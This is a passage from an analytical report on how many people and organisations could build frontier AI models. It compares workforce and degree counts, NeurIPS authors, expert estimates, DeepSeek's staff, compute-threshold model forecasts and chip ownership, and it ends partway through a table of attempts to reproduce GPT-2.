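The new count is still a much better measure of who builds AI than CSET's old one. In 2021 CSET selected 54 occupations whose members took part in AI development or could do so, and counted 14 million American workers in them as of 2018. When Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita applied the old definition to current data, they got nearly 28 million, 54 times their own figure. The old definition covers people whom employers might recruit or retrain, so the two counts measure different things. As with Element AI's counts, treating them as one series would be a mistake,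 because the AI workforce would appear to have shrunk by 96% since 2018.

### Counting degrees instead of jobs

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, argued in January 2025 that workers move between industries, especially when one is growing quickly. For example, someone trained in machine learning may work in finance this year and at an AI company the next. To include such potential recruits, CEA's *AI Talent Report* counts degrees, and classes 154 of 2,320 academic fields as relevant to AI software or hardware.

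The result depends heavily on which fields are included. American universities awarded 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2022 and 1,484 in computer science. CEA includes both, reasoning that many computer scientists could work for AI companies. It also includes chemical engineering, because it is used to make computer hardware. That makes sense for a study of the whole industry, but few chemical engineers could train a language model.

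A degree filter also misses people. CEA notes that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. Interface cites a 2024 survey of 65,000 contributors to the programming site Stack Overflow, in which only 66% of developers had a bachelor's or master's degree. Counting the American pool this way raises a further problem, because non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-relevant doctorates in 2022 and some of them will have left the country.

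Degrees and job advertisements give very different rates of growth. From 2015 to 2022, the number of doctorates relevant to AI software grew by 2.9% a year and the number of master's degrees by 8.5%, while advertisements for AI software jobs grew by 31.7%. Over ten years, those rates would multiply the annual numbers by 1.3, 2.3 and 16. CEA concludes that supply is lagging behind demand. A forecaster who uses advertisements to estimate the pool's growth would therefore overestimate that growth, perhaps by a lot. The degree figures can mislead too, because they count each year's new graduates, and the total number of graduates can grow faster or slower than the number of new ones.

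### From an AI job to a frontier model

A job developing AI is weak evidence that someone could build a frontier model. CSET's definition covers people who fine-tune or deploy existing models and people who write the software around them. Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers account for nearly 45% of the advertisements it identified, and managers make up a large part of the estimated workforce. Interface's top tier is a better indicator because it requires deep learning, but it would still include an engineer who adapts an existing vision model to inspect factory parts. This difference in scope helps explain why CSET counted 519,000 builders in one country, while Interface's German proportions imply only about 230,000 deep learning specialists worldwide.

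Rao's guess that fewer than 1,000 people could build a frontier model gives a rough idea of how strongly a job title indicates that ability. Suppose there are exactly 1,000 such people and Interface's search found them all. The chance of picking one at random would be 1 in 659,000 from the 659 million profiles, 1 in 1,600 from the pool of 1.6 million, and 1 in 230 from the 230,000 top-tier specialists. Being in the pool raises the chance about 400 times, but it remains below 0.1%. If there were 20,000 such people, about 1 in 12 top-tier specialists would qualify.

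The search will have missed some of these people. Interface acknowledges that many people in AI have titles such as "Lead Scientist" or "Principal Engineer", which its keywords don't catch unless the profile also lists a matching skill. The search also probably missed most of the staff of companies like DeepSeek because of gaps in the Chinese data.

The larger problem is that titles and skills rarely show the scale of someone's work. Two machine learning engineers can have the same title and list the same skills even if one has trained small models on a single chip and the other has kept a training run going across thousands of chips. None of the three methods screens for experience of training large models, which Rethink Priorities treated as a requirement in its estimate for replicating GPT-3.

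## Researchers with a record in leading AI work

Publishing at a top conference or helping to train a leading model is better evidence of ability than a job title. Estimates that count only people with such a record range from fewer than 150 to about half a million. DeepSeek offers a way to test these estimates. The company, founded in 2023 with no record of its own, built models that competed with the best American ones and published the names of the people who worked on them.

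### Authors at a leading conference

The annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the most selective in AI. For 2025 it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). Element AI found fewer authors, 22,400, at 21 conferences in 2018.

Carnegie took over the study from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, and kept its method so that readers could compare the editions. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the researchers drew a random sample of accepted papers, looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and recorded where each had studied and where each now worked. For 2025 Carnegie used AI tools to process a much larger sample, about 40% of all authors.

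| Conference | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Share accepted | Authors in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,614 | 1,428 | 21.6% | 675 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 25.7% | 867 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | – | 5,823 | – | Over 10,000 |

The sample affects the study's estimates of where authors work, but not the total number of authors. MacroPolo's results were accurate to within about 7 percentage points. If Carnegie chose its authors at random, sampling error would be below one point. Any mistakes the AI tools made in looking people up would add to that error, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce them.

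A list of conference authors covers China far better than the profile data that LinkedIn and Interface used. Carnegie found that 41% of the 2025 authors (roughly 10,500 people) worked in China and 34% (roughly 8,700) in the United States. In 2022, 27% worked in China and 46% in the United States.

The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS rose fourfold between 2019 and 2025, or about 26% a year, compared with Davidson's figure of 11% a year for AI researchers. Over ten years, a class would grow about tenfold at 26% a year but less than threefold at 11%, so taking M/N from NeurIPS would give a much higher forecast.

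Some of that growth came from the organisers accepting a larger share of submissions. Between 2019 and 2022, submissions rose by 57% and acceptances by 87%. At the 2019 acceptance rate, the 2022 conference would have had about 2,250 papers, so the higher rate accounts for about a third of the increase in accepted papers.

Even if the acceptance rate stayed constant, the standard could change. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as a proxy for roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. If the field doubles, so does the number of people in its top 20%, whether or not the newcomers are as good as existing researchers. Carnegie Endowment likens NeurIPS authors to the Navy SEALs, an American special forces unit, but 25,677 is a large number of people for an elite group.

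MacroPolo also studied a smaller group, the 955 researchers who wrote the papers selected for oral presentation at the 2022 conference. Those papers made up about 2% of submissions, compared with 0.5% in 2019, so this standard had changed as well. The total is close to Rao's guess that under 1,000 people can build a frontier model, but the two groups probably overlap only partly, since researchers can earn an oral presentation with a theoretical result and never train a large model.

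The 2019 conference sample included at least one future developer of leading models. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 people from the sample with first degrees from China who were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

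One founder among 100 people in six years gives a base rate of 1%, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. This rate also covers only founding such a company, which is much rarer than working on a frontier model. Another 41 of the 100 were at American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms, and some may well have helped build leading models there.

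### When companies stop publishing

Author counts are biased towards people who are free to publish, which matters most if the leading developers keep their work secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models.

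A company can keep its models secret and still let its staff publish other research, so these figures don't show how many people have disappeared from the conference lists. The ranking of institutions by amount of research at NeurIPS offers a hint, since Google came first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Google may have published less, or Peking University more, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. A university now leads the ranking, although nearly all notable models come from companies.

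Such a loss would barely change the total number of authors. Suppose that exactly 1,000 people can build a frontier model and that all of them are among the 25,677 authors. An author picked at random then has a 1 in 26 chance of being one of them, compared with 1 in 230 for Interface's top tier under the same assumption. If 800 of the 1,000 stop publishing, the number of authors falls by only 3%, but the chance drops to 1 in 124. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would overestimate the chance by a factor of almost five.

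### Half a million authors and inventors

Looser publication filters give much larger pools. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) analysed a dataset of over 350,000 AI scientists, nearly 14 times the number of authors at NeurIPS 2025.

Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people by visible AI output, such as research, data repositories and new models. The data include 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed is about 523,000 people, excluding China, which Zeki's data don't cover.

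The filter for "top" authors and inventors in these charts can't be very strict. The German figure is nearly three times the 17,000 deep learning specialists Interface found there, although Interface's poor coverage of Germany explains part of the gap. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialisms, so the count must include many people who apply AI to medical problems. Only 42% of the American group and 19% of the Indian group have a doctorate. Requiring one would cut the American count to about 93,000.

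Coverage also looks uneven. Zeki's data include fewer people in South Korea (5,960) than in Singapore (6,610), which has a far smaller population. Yet South Korea released five notable models in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China. Zeki's sources probably miss many South Koreans.

*China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. The number of NeurIPS authors working in China is about one-fifth of that count, while the number working in the United States is only 1/25 of the count of American authors and inventors. The Chinese count is therefore probably much stricter, and adding it to the 523,000 to get a world total would make China's share of researchers look far too small.

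### What Rao, Luan and Altman were counting

People who hire for leading laboratories know things that no database records, such as who kept a difficult training run going. Three of them have given numbers in interviews. Rao spoke to The Verge in December 2024. In August 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave Heath an estimate in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. Luan had led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-3. Sam Altman spoke to CNBC in August 2025, in an interview that Ma reported.

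| Speaker | Number of people | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Luan | Under 150 | Planning and training a whole frontier model, well enough for Luan to trust them with a huge computing budget |
| Luan | About 500 more | Contributing a great deal to a team led by such people |
| Rao | Under 1,000 | Building a new frontier model, as a researcher |
| Altman | "Tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands" | Finding the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence |

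Rao and Luan seem to agree on a total of under 1,000, but in both interviews the journalist suggested that number. The Verge's interviewer asked Rao whether it was under 1,000, and Rao answered "Yeah". Luan gave the figures 150 and 500 unprompted, then agreed when Heath remarked that the total was still below 1,000. The sum of Luan's own figures, 650, is therefore more informative. Rao's answer also leaves out the infrastructure specialists that a project needs.

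Luan's figure of 150 refers to people he would trust with enough computing power to train a frontier model, not people who have been given it. The number of organisations with that much computing power is a separate limit.

Luan and Rao differ on how fast the group can grow. Rao expected more infrastructure specialists but thought top researchers would stay scarce, and compared finding one to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. Luan said some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. If so, a student not counted today could join the 150 during a ten-year forecast.

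Luan still expected the group to stay fairly small, because each decision in training a model affects all the others. Software companies can give separate features to separate teams, but a training project works better with a few excellent people than with many average ones. The number of experienced leaders therefore depends heavily on the number of projects. If the world had ten frontier projects with 15 senior positions each, it would have 150 experienced leaders, however many other people could have learned the job.

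More frontier projects would produce more experienced people, so growth in the reference class of experienced people is partly a result of what the forecaster wants to predict. Using that growth to forecast new projects would be close to circular.

Altman called the pay offers a bet on a handful of people, but he said the number who could find the remaining ideas was "much bigger than people think". He estimated that companies could find "many thousands" of such people, and that there are tens or hundreds of thousands in the world.

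Finding the ideas that lead to superintelligence sounds harder than training another frontier model, yet Altman's lowest figure is more than 60 times Luan's 150. The two estimates are consistent only if Altman was counting people with the talent to do the work, including those who have never had the chance. Luan's remark about how quickly newcomers reach the frontier somewhat supports that reading. But Altman didn't explain how he arrived at his figure, and nobody can check how many people could make discoveries that haven't been made yet.

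All three speakers had an interest in the answer. Rao helped recruit researchers for Databricks, which had bought his previous company, MosaicML, for $1.3 billion. That price looks more reasonable if such people are scarce. Luan had moved to Amazon with most of his start-up's technical team, and he called the market's prices for experienced people "totally rational" because there were so few. He also advised job seekers to join small teams with a lot of computing power, the kind he said Amazon was building.

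Altman had the opposite interest. He said Meta had been offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. If hundreds of thousands of people could do the same work, those offers were wasteful and OpenAI could replace anyone who left. These interests may have widened the gap between the estimates, but the difference between experience and potential explains more of it.

### Staff at the leading laboratories

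Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff and that Google DeepMind had considerably more. If each had only 2,000, the three would employ 6,000 people. Luan's 650 would then be at most 11% of their staff, and less if some of the 650 worked elsewhere.

Epoch AI's headcounts are rough and come from company disclosures and media reports. Where it had no recent figure for OpenAI or Anthropic, it assumed that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. The figures are also hard to compare across companies, because Epoch AI counts the main AI division at Google but the whole company at OpenAI, including support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted.

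Staff growth can also exaggerate the growth in researchers. Epoch AI found that the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these jobs are technical but involve helping customers use AI. If a company with 2,000 staff, 17% of them in sales, hired another 2,000 people, 31% of them for sales, its total staff would double, but the number outside sales would rise by only 83%.

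Counting the people credited on a model's papers gives a narrower count. OpenAI credited 265 people on the system card for o1, which describes how the model performed in safety tests. That is well above Luan's 150, even though it covers only one model from one company. Most of the 265 presumably worked on one part of o1 and could not have directed the whole project, which was the ability Luan had in mind.

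### Would an expert count have included DeepSeek?

The figure for o1 comes from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston used it as a comparison for DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched o1 on reasoning tasks in January 2025.

Zegart and Johnston counted 223 people named on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, had profiles for 211 of them and information on employers or universities for 201. Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked in China. Another 49 (24%) had been at an American institution, most for just one year.

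The same researchers' update, Hoover Institution (2026), added two papers and raised the total to 356 people. The pattern hardly changed. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (54%) had spent their whole careers in China and 80 (30%) had some American affiliation. Foreign training was common at DeepSeek, but most of its staff had none, so a count based on American universities or companies would have missed them.

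DeepSeek's author lists include people who did not design or train the models. The V3 paper names 197 people, about a quarter of whom worked wholly or partly on data annotation or on business and compliance. For R1, DeepSeek named 18 people as core contributors. Zegart and Johnston identified 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers they studied.

Zegart and Johnston argue that the publications of DeepSeek's researchers contradict news reports that portrayed them as young and inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. For the 31 people on every paper, the medians were 501 and 10. The medians for OpenAI's o1 group were 338 and 6. OpenAI's average was about four times DeepSeek's because a few of its researchers were extremely well known, but typical members of the two groups had similar records.

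That comparison doesn't show how experienced DeepSeek's staff looked beforehand. Zegart and Johnston collected the data in February 2025, when other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's own papers for up to a year. Each person on a 200-author paper is credited with all its citations. By the 2026 update, the median citation count had risen from 249 to 681, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 work received. The same people must have had fewer citations in 2023, though neither study reports how many fewer.

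OpenAlex also seems to combine the records of some of these researchers with those of other people of the same name. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely former employers for people who build language models.

The data on people who worked on every paper give another reason for doubt. The first study found 31 people on all five papers, and the update found 31 on all seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same people. Yet the number who had spent their whole careers in China fell from 14 to 10, even though all 31 were still writing papers for a company in China. Changes in the catalogue are a more likely explanation than four of them taking jobs abroad. Confusing researchers with namesakes tends to add publications and foreign employers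 to their records, so the studies may overstate both the experience of DeepSeek's staff and their ties to the United States.

Whether an expert count in 2023 would have included these people depends mainly on how strict its criteria were. A count of everyone with a publication would probably have included most of them. Even in 2025, about one in ten would have been hard to find through their publications, because OpenAlex had no profile for 12 of the 223, and another ten had very few publications and almost no citations.

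A strict publication filter would have missed at least half of DeepSeek's authors. Tencent Research Institute's 2017 list of leading academics required more than 30 papers at top AI conferences, while the median DeepSeek author had 24 publications of any kind by 2025, and fewer in 2023. Luan's filter would probably have excluded nearly everyone, because it requires people to have already learned from training very large models. DeepSeek published its first paper on a large language model in January 2024, so most of its staff probably gained that experience at the company. The four core contributors to its June 2024 coding model were also core contributors to R1 seven months later.

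DeepSeek therefore counts against treating Luan's 150, or any list of established experts, as an upper limit on how many people can build a leading model. It is much less useful for choosing a base rate for a larger pool. Zegart and Johnston studied the company because it had succeeded, and a forecaster also needs to know how many teams with similar records tried and failed. If 20 such teams failed, the success rate would be 1 in 21. If none did, DeepSeek would be one success in one attempt, which is compatible with almost any rate.

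## Organisations with the aim or the computing power

Most of DeepSeek's staff probably learned to train large models after they joined a company that had the chips and wanted to build such models. Some estimates therefore count organisations instead of people. Organisations announce their aims, release models under their own names and sign contracts for chips, so a researcher can list them without judging anyone's skill. These lists have tens or hundreds of entries instead of thousands or millions.

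### Projects that set out to build AGI

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published the first survey of AGI projects in 2017. He defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains and included only active projects working towards it, leaving out work on narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. He searched academic surveys, the proceedings of AGI conferences, existing lists and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

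That is growth of about 17% a year, though some of it may come from a more thorough search, since the second survey could build on the first. Most of the projects found in 2017 were small or medium-sized. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that set out mainly to simulate and understand the brain. DeepMind and OpenAI went on to lead the field, and the Human Brain Project ended in 2023.

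A declared aim has been a rough guide to which organisations build which systems. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist when either survey came out. DeepMind was on the first list and wanted to build AGI, but by 2020 it had not seen the value of a model like GPT-3, the kind that turned out to matter. Founders also now have a financial reason to declare the aim, whether or not they have the means to achieve it. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised more than $1 billion within about a year and a half.

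### What the thresholds measure

Computing power is harder to fake than a stated aim. Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

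The hardware behind these numbers follows from figures in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision, and training runs achieve 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, a run that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and uses 10^25 FLOP needs

10^25 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2,900 chips.

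Including servers and networking, each chip costs $24,000 to $48,000, so buying the hardware would cost $70 million to $140 million. Meeting the higher threshold would cost ten times as much.

### Forecasting the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will cross these thresholds, using Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

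Kumar and Manning begin with all the computing power used for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates: 3.4-fold, from an analysis of chip supply and investment, and 6.3-fold, from the growth of total training compute in the database. They gave the first estimate three times the weight of the second and acknowledge that this weighting was subjective.

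Next, Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of computing power goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years, as opposed to experiments or answering users' requests. This share is uncertain. In an Epoch AI model of the economy, it was 90% in 2024, more than twice their starting figure.

The last step divides the training compute among models, and the forecast depends on the largest model's share. If that share is half, at most one other developer can train a model that size, whereas a share of 5% leaves room for 20 such models in total. In past years the share was mostly between 10% and 50%, and Kumar and Manning allow anything from about 5% to 50%. They divide the rest using a pattern in the data, in which models ten times larger receive about ten times as much compute as a group. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra,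 took 90% of the total, and the next group down took about 9%. The program then draws models at random from each group until the compute runs out, and repeats the process 1,000 times.

The median estimate is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148.

These totals grow quickly because the thresholds are fixed. Kumar and Manning also counted the models released each year that are within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. The median count stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the largest model takes 20% of all training compute, models near the frontier together take 90%, and they average 30% of the largest model's compute. Each then takes an average of 0.30 × 20% = 6% of the total, so there are 90 ÷ 6 = 15 of them. The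 total amount of compute cancels out, so a tenfold increase makes the models larger without changing their number, which depends only on how concentrated the compute is.

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had used data from the same years to set the method's inputs. The intervals were also wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54.

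Epoch AI published a separate forecast a month later that worked in the opposite direction. It first estimated the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. To estimate how many models would pass a given threshold, it then used past data on how much smaller other models are, and trends in the number of notable models released each year and the number near the frontier. Its median forecast is about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028, compared with 24 and 47 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models, if investment stalls, to 528, if the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion.

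The two forecasts share a database, so their rough agreement for 2027 is not independent confirmation. They also give a similar picture of the number of models near the frontier, since Epoch AI's median for 2030 is only 11. Its forecasts for that number range widely, from 3 to 56, because the past trend is weak.

### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the latest from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning forecast 32 to 64 such models by the end of 2025, so the count had reached the bottom of their range with about six months to go. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold, which would bring the total to 55.

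The count is inexact, because only nine of the 33 estimates are of high precision and ten are speculative. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred a language model's training compute from its test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Secrecy has also made it harder to identify the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the largest run it knows of is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Larger runs have very likely taken place since then.

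The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three companies account for more than half. The other 14 came from xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, the Chinese start-up Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

A forecast of the number of models is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations will be building them. Reaching the median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 would take 132 more in three and a half years. The same 12 developers could supply them all by releasing about three each a year. If the ratio of models to developers stayed at 33 to 12 instead, there would be 60 developers. Treating 165 models as 165 organisations would thus overestimate the number of organisations by a factor of about three to 14.

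If each of the 12 developers had between 25 people (GPT-3's core team) and 265 (the number credited on o1), they would have 300 to about 3,200 people in total. Multiplying by the 33 models instead would count the same people repeatedly, because one team often works on several models in a row.

DeepSeek is not on the list of 33, although its R1 model matched o1, which is on it. Either DeepSeek used less than 10^25 FLOP or Epoch AI could not establish that it had used more. If it used less, the threshold excluded a team that had matched o1 with less computing power.

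### Falling costs and the two pools

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, because chips do more calculation per dollar and better algorithms need less calculation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two examples. An image classifier that identified 93% of test pictures correctly cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

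Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that the price of a given capability falls, so more organisations can afford to train a model with it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the organisations that spend most move further ahead in absolute terms. They reach each new capability first and may keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

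An invented example shows the two effects together. Training a model with a certain capability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Five organisations can spend $100 million on a training run, another 20 can spend $5 million, and another 200 can spend $500,000. Two of the five triple their spending every year, and everyone else's budget stays the same. An organisation counts as at the frontier if it spends at least a tenth as much as the largest spender.

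| Invented example | Cost of the capability | Organisations that can afford it | Largest budget | Organisations at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | 5 | $100 million | 5 |
| After 1 year | $33 million | 5 | $300 million | 5 |
| After 2 years | $11 million | 5 | $900 million | 5 |
| After 3 years | $3.7 million | 25 | $2.7 billion | 2 |
| After 4 years | $1.2 million | 25 | $8.1 billion | 2 |
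| After 5 years | $410,000 | 225 | $24.3 billion | 2 |

In five years, the number of organisations that can reach the fixed capability grows from 5 to 225, while the number at the frontier falls from 5 to 2. The other three fell behind only because these two spent so much more. Those three can still train far better models than before, since their $100 million now buys what would have cost $24.3 billion at the start.

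The timing depends on how fast costs fall, which is uncertain. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year and expects chip performance per dollar to improve about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates would cut costs by a factor of 2.3 to 6.9 a year. Costs must fall 200-fold before the 200 smallest organisations can afford the capability, which would take a little over six years at the slow rate and less than three at the fast one.

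There is some evidence that the first pool grows in this way. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, plus 86 that might qualify. At that scale, slightly below GPT-3's, training cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. About 14 months later, Epoch AI counted at least 324 such models, roughly two to four times as many, depending on how many of the 86 qualified. These are counts of models, and some developers made several. Even at this modest scale, companies alone developed 71 of the 81 models, and academics alone developed two.

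Pilz and colleagues kept every organisation's spending constant in their basic model, but they note that the largest investors have increased theirs much faster than others. More recent figures from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* support this. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. These sums cover experiments and serving customers as well as training. The largest companies may also keep their best algorithms to themselves, in which case their costs fall faster than everyone else's.

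The lead could shrink if models reached what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where extra computing power no longer makes them more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so spending more could improve them little, and smaller developers could catch up. General-purpose models show few signs of having reached a ceiling. Their developers are multiplying their budgets, so they probably don't think they have reached one, although they could be wrong.

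Smaller organisations can also get a capability without paying to train it. The basic model assumes that they can use only what they train themselves, but Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months. The access effect is therefore faster than training costs alone would suggest.

The pool a forecaster needs depends on what "advanced AI" means. If it means a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to design a dangerous pathogen, the pool will keep growing as training gets cheaper, even if only two organisations could reach that level at first. If it means the most capable models at the time, the pool may stay at a dozen or so organisations, or shrink. Forecasters therefore can't use the growth factor M/N for the first pool to estimate growth in the second.

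### Owning, hosting and renting chips

Counting the organisations with enough computing power requires a rule for deciding who each chip belongs to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but its sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world total.

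Ownership of AI computing power is just as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) hold more than 70% of it, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter. Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

The organisations that own computing power often don't develop advanced AI themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

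| Laboratory | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Filtering by ownership would therefore exclude two of the three largest users, including the one that probably used the most, and would include Oracle, which mainly rents its chips out.

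A filter based on location has a similar flaw. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. American law allowed such rentals at the time. If a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as its specifications suggest, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 85 days. An estimate based on China's share of the world's chips, or on the 5% that its companies own, would miss Tencent's ability to do this.

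Renting chips for a single training run is also much cheaper than buying them. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 2,900 H100s for 100 days would cost about $21 million, compared with at least $70 million to buy them. There is also no overall shortage of chips. If Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's supply, there are about 20 million, enough for nearly 7,000 simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP, whereas twelve developers had produced 33 such models.

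There isn't enough spare computing power for thousands more organisations to develop advanced AI now. Most of the chips are busy with other work, and a developer needs far more computing power than the final training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that most of what OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024 went to experiments. Large customers also reserve chips years ahead. The Carnegie Endowment describes contracts of five to seven years in Southeast Asia, which a newcomer with $21 million could not sign.

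Even famous researchers with a lot of money face this limit. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* describes how Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, both former leaders of OpenAI, started their own companies but still find it hard to compete with OpenAI and Google. Training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025. Sutskever and Murati would presumably pass any reasonable test of skill, and may well be among Luan's 150, but that does not give them a computing budget like OpenAI's.

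Actual use is therefore a better filter than ownership or location, though it goes out of date quickly and leaves out organisations that could rent enough chips but have chosen not to. It also depends on whom the owners choose to supply, and some owners compete with the organisations that rent from them. For example, SpaceX, whose laboratory is fifth in the table, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

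## Teams that reproduced leading models

Owners of computing power sometimes lend it to people with no budget. In 2019, Google gave free use of its chips to an undergraduate in Munich and, separately, to two master's students at Brown University. Both parties tried to copy GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model at the time. OpenAI had announced the model that February but withheld its largest version. Only one attempt succeeded.

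Attempts to reproduce leading models are direct evidence of a team's ability, because the results can be measured. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the copy was and how much help the team had. The table lists attempts to match GPT-2, GPT-3, o1 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Delays are counted from the announcement of the original.

| Original | Attempt | Team | Computing power | Delay | Result |
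|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Leahy's model | One undergraduate | Google's chips for about a week | 4 months | Much worse |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | Two master's students and two co-authors | Google's chips, worth about $50,000 | 6 months | Similar at predicting text |
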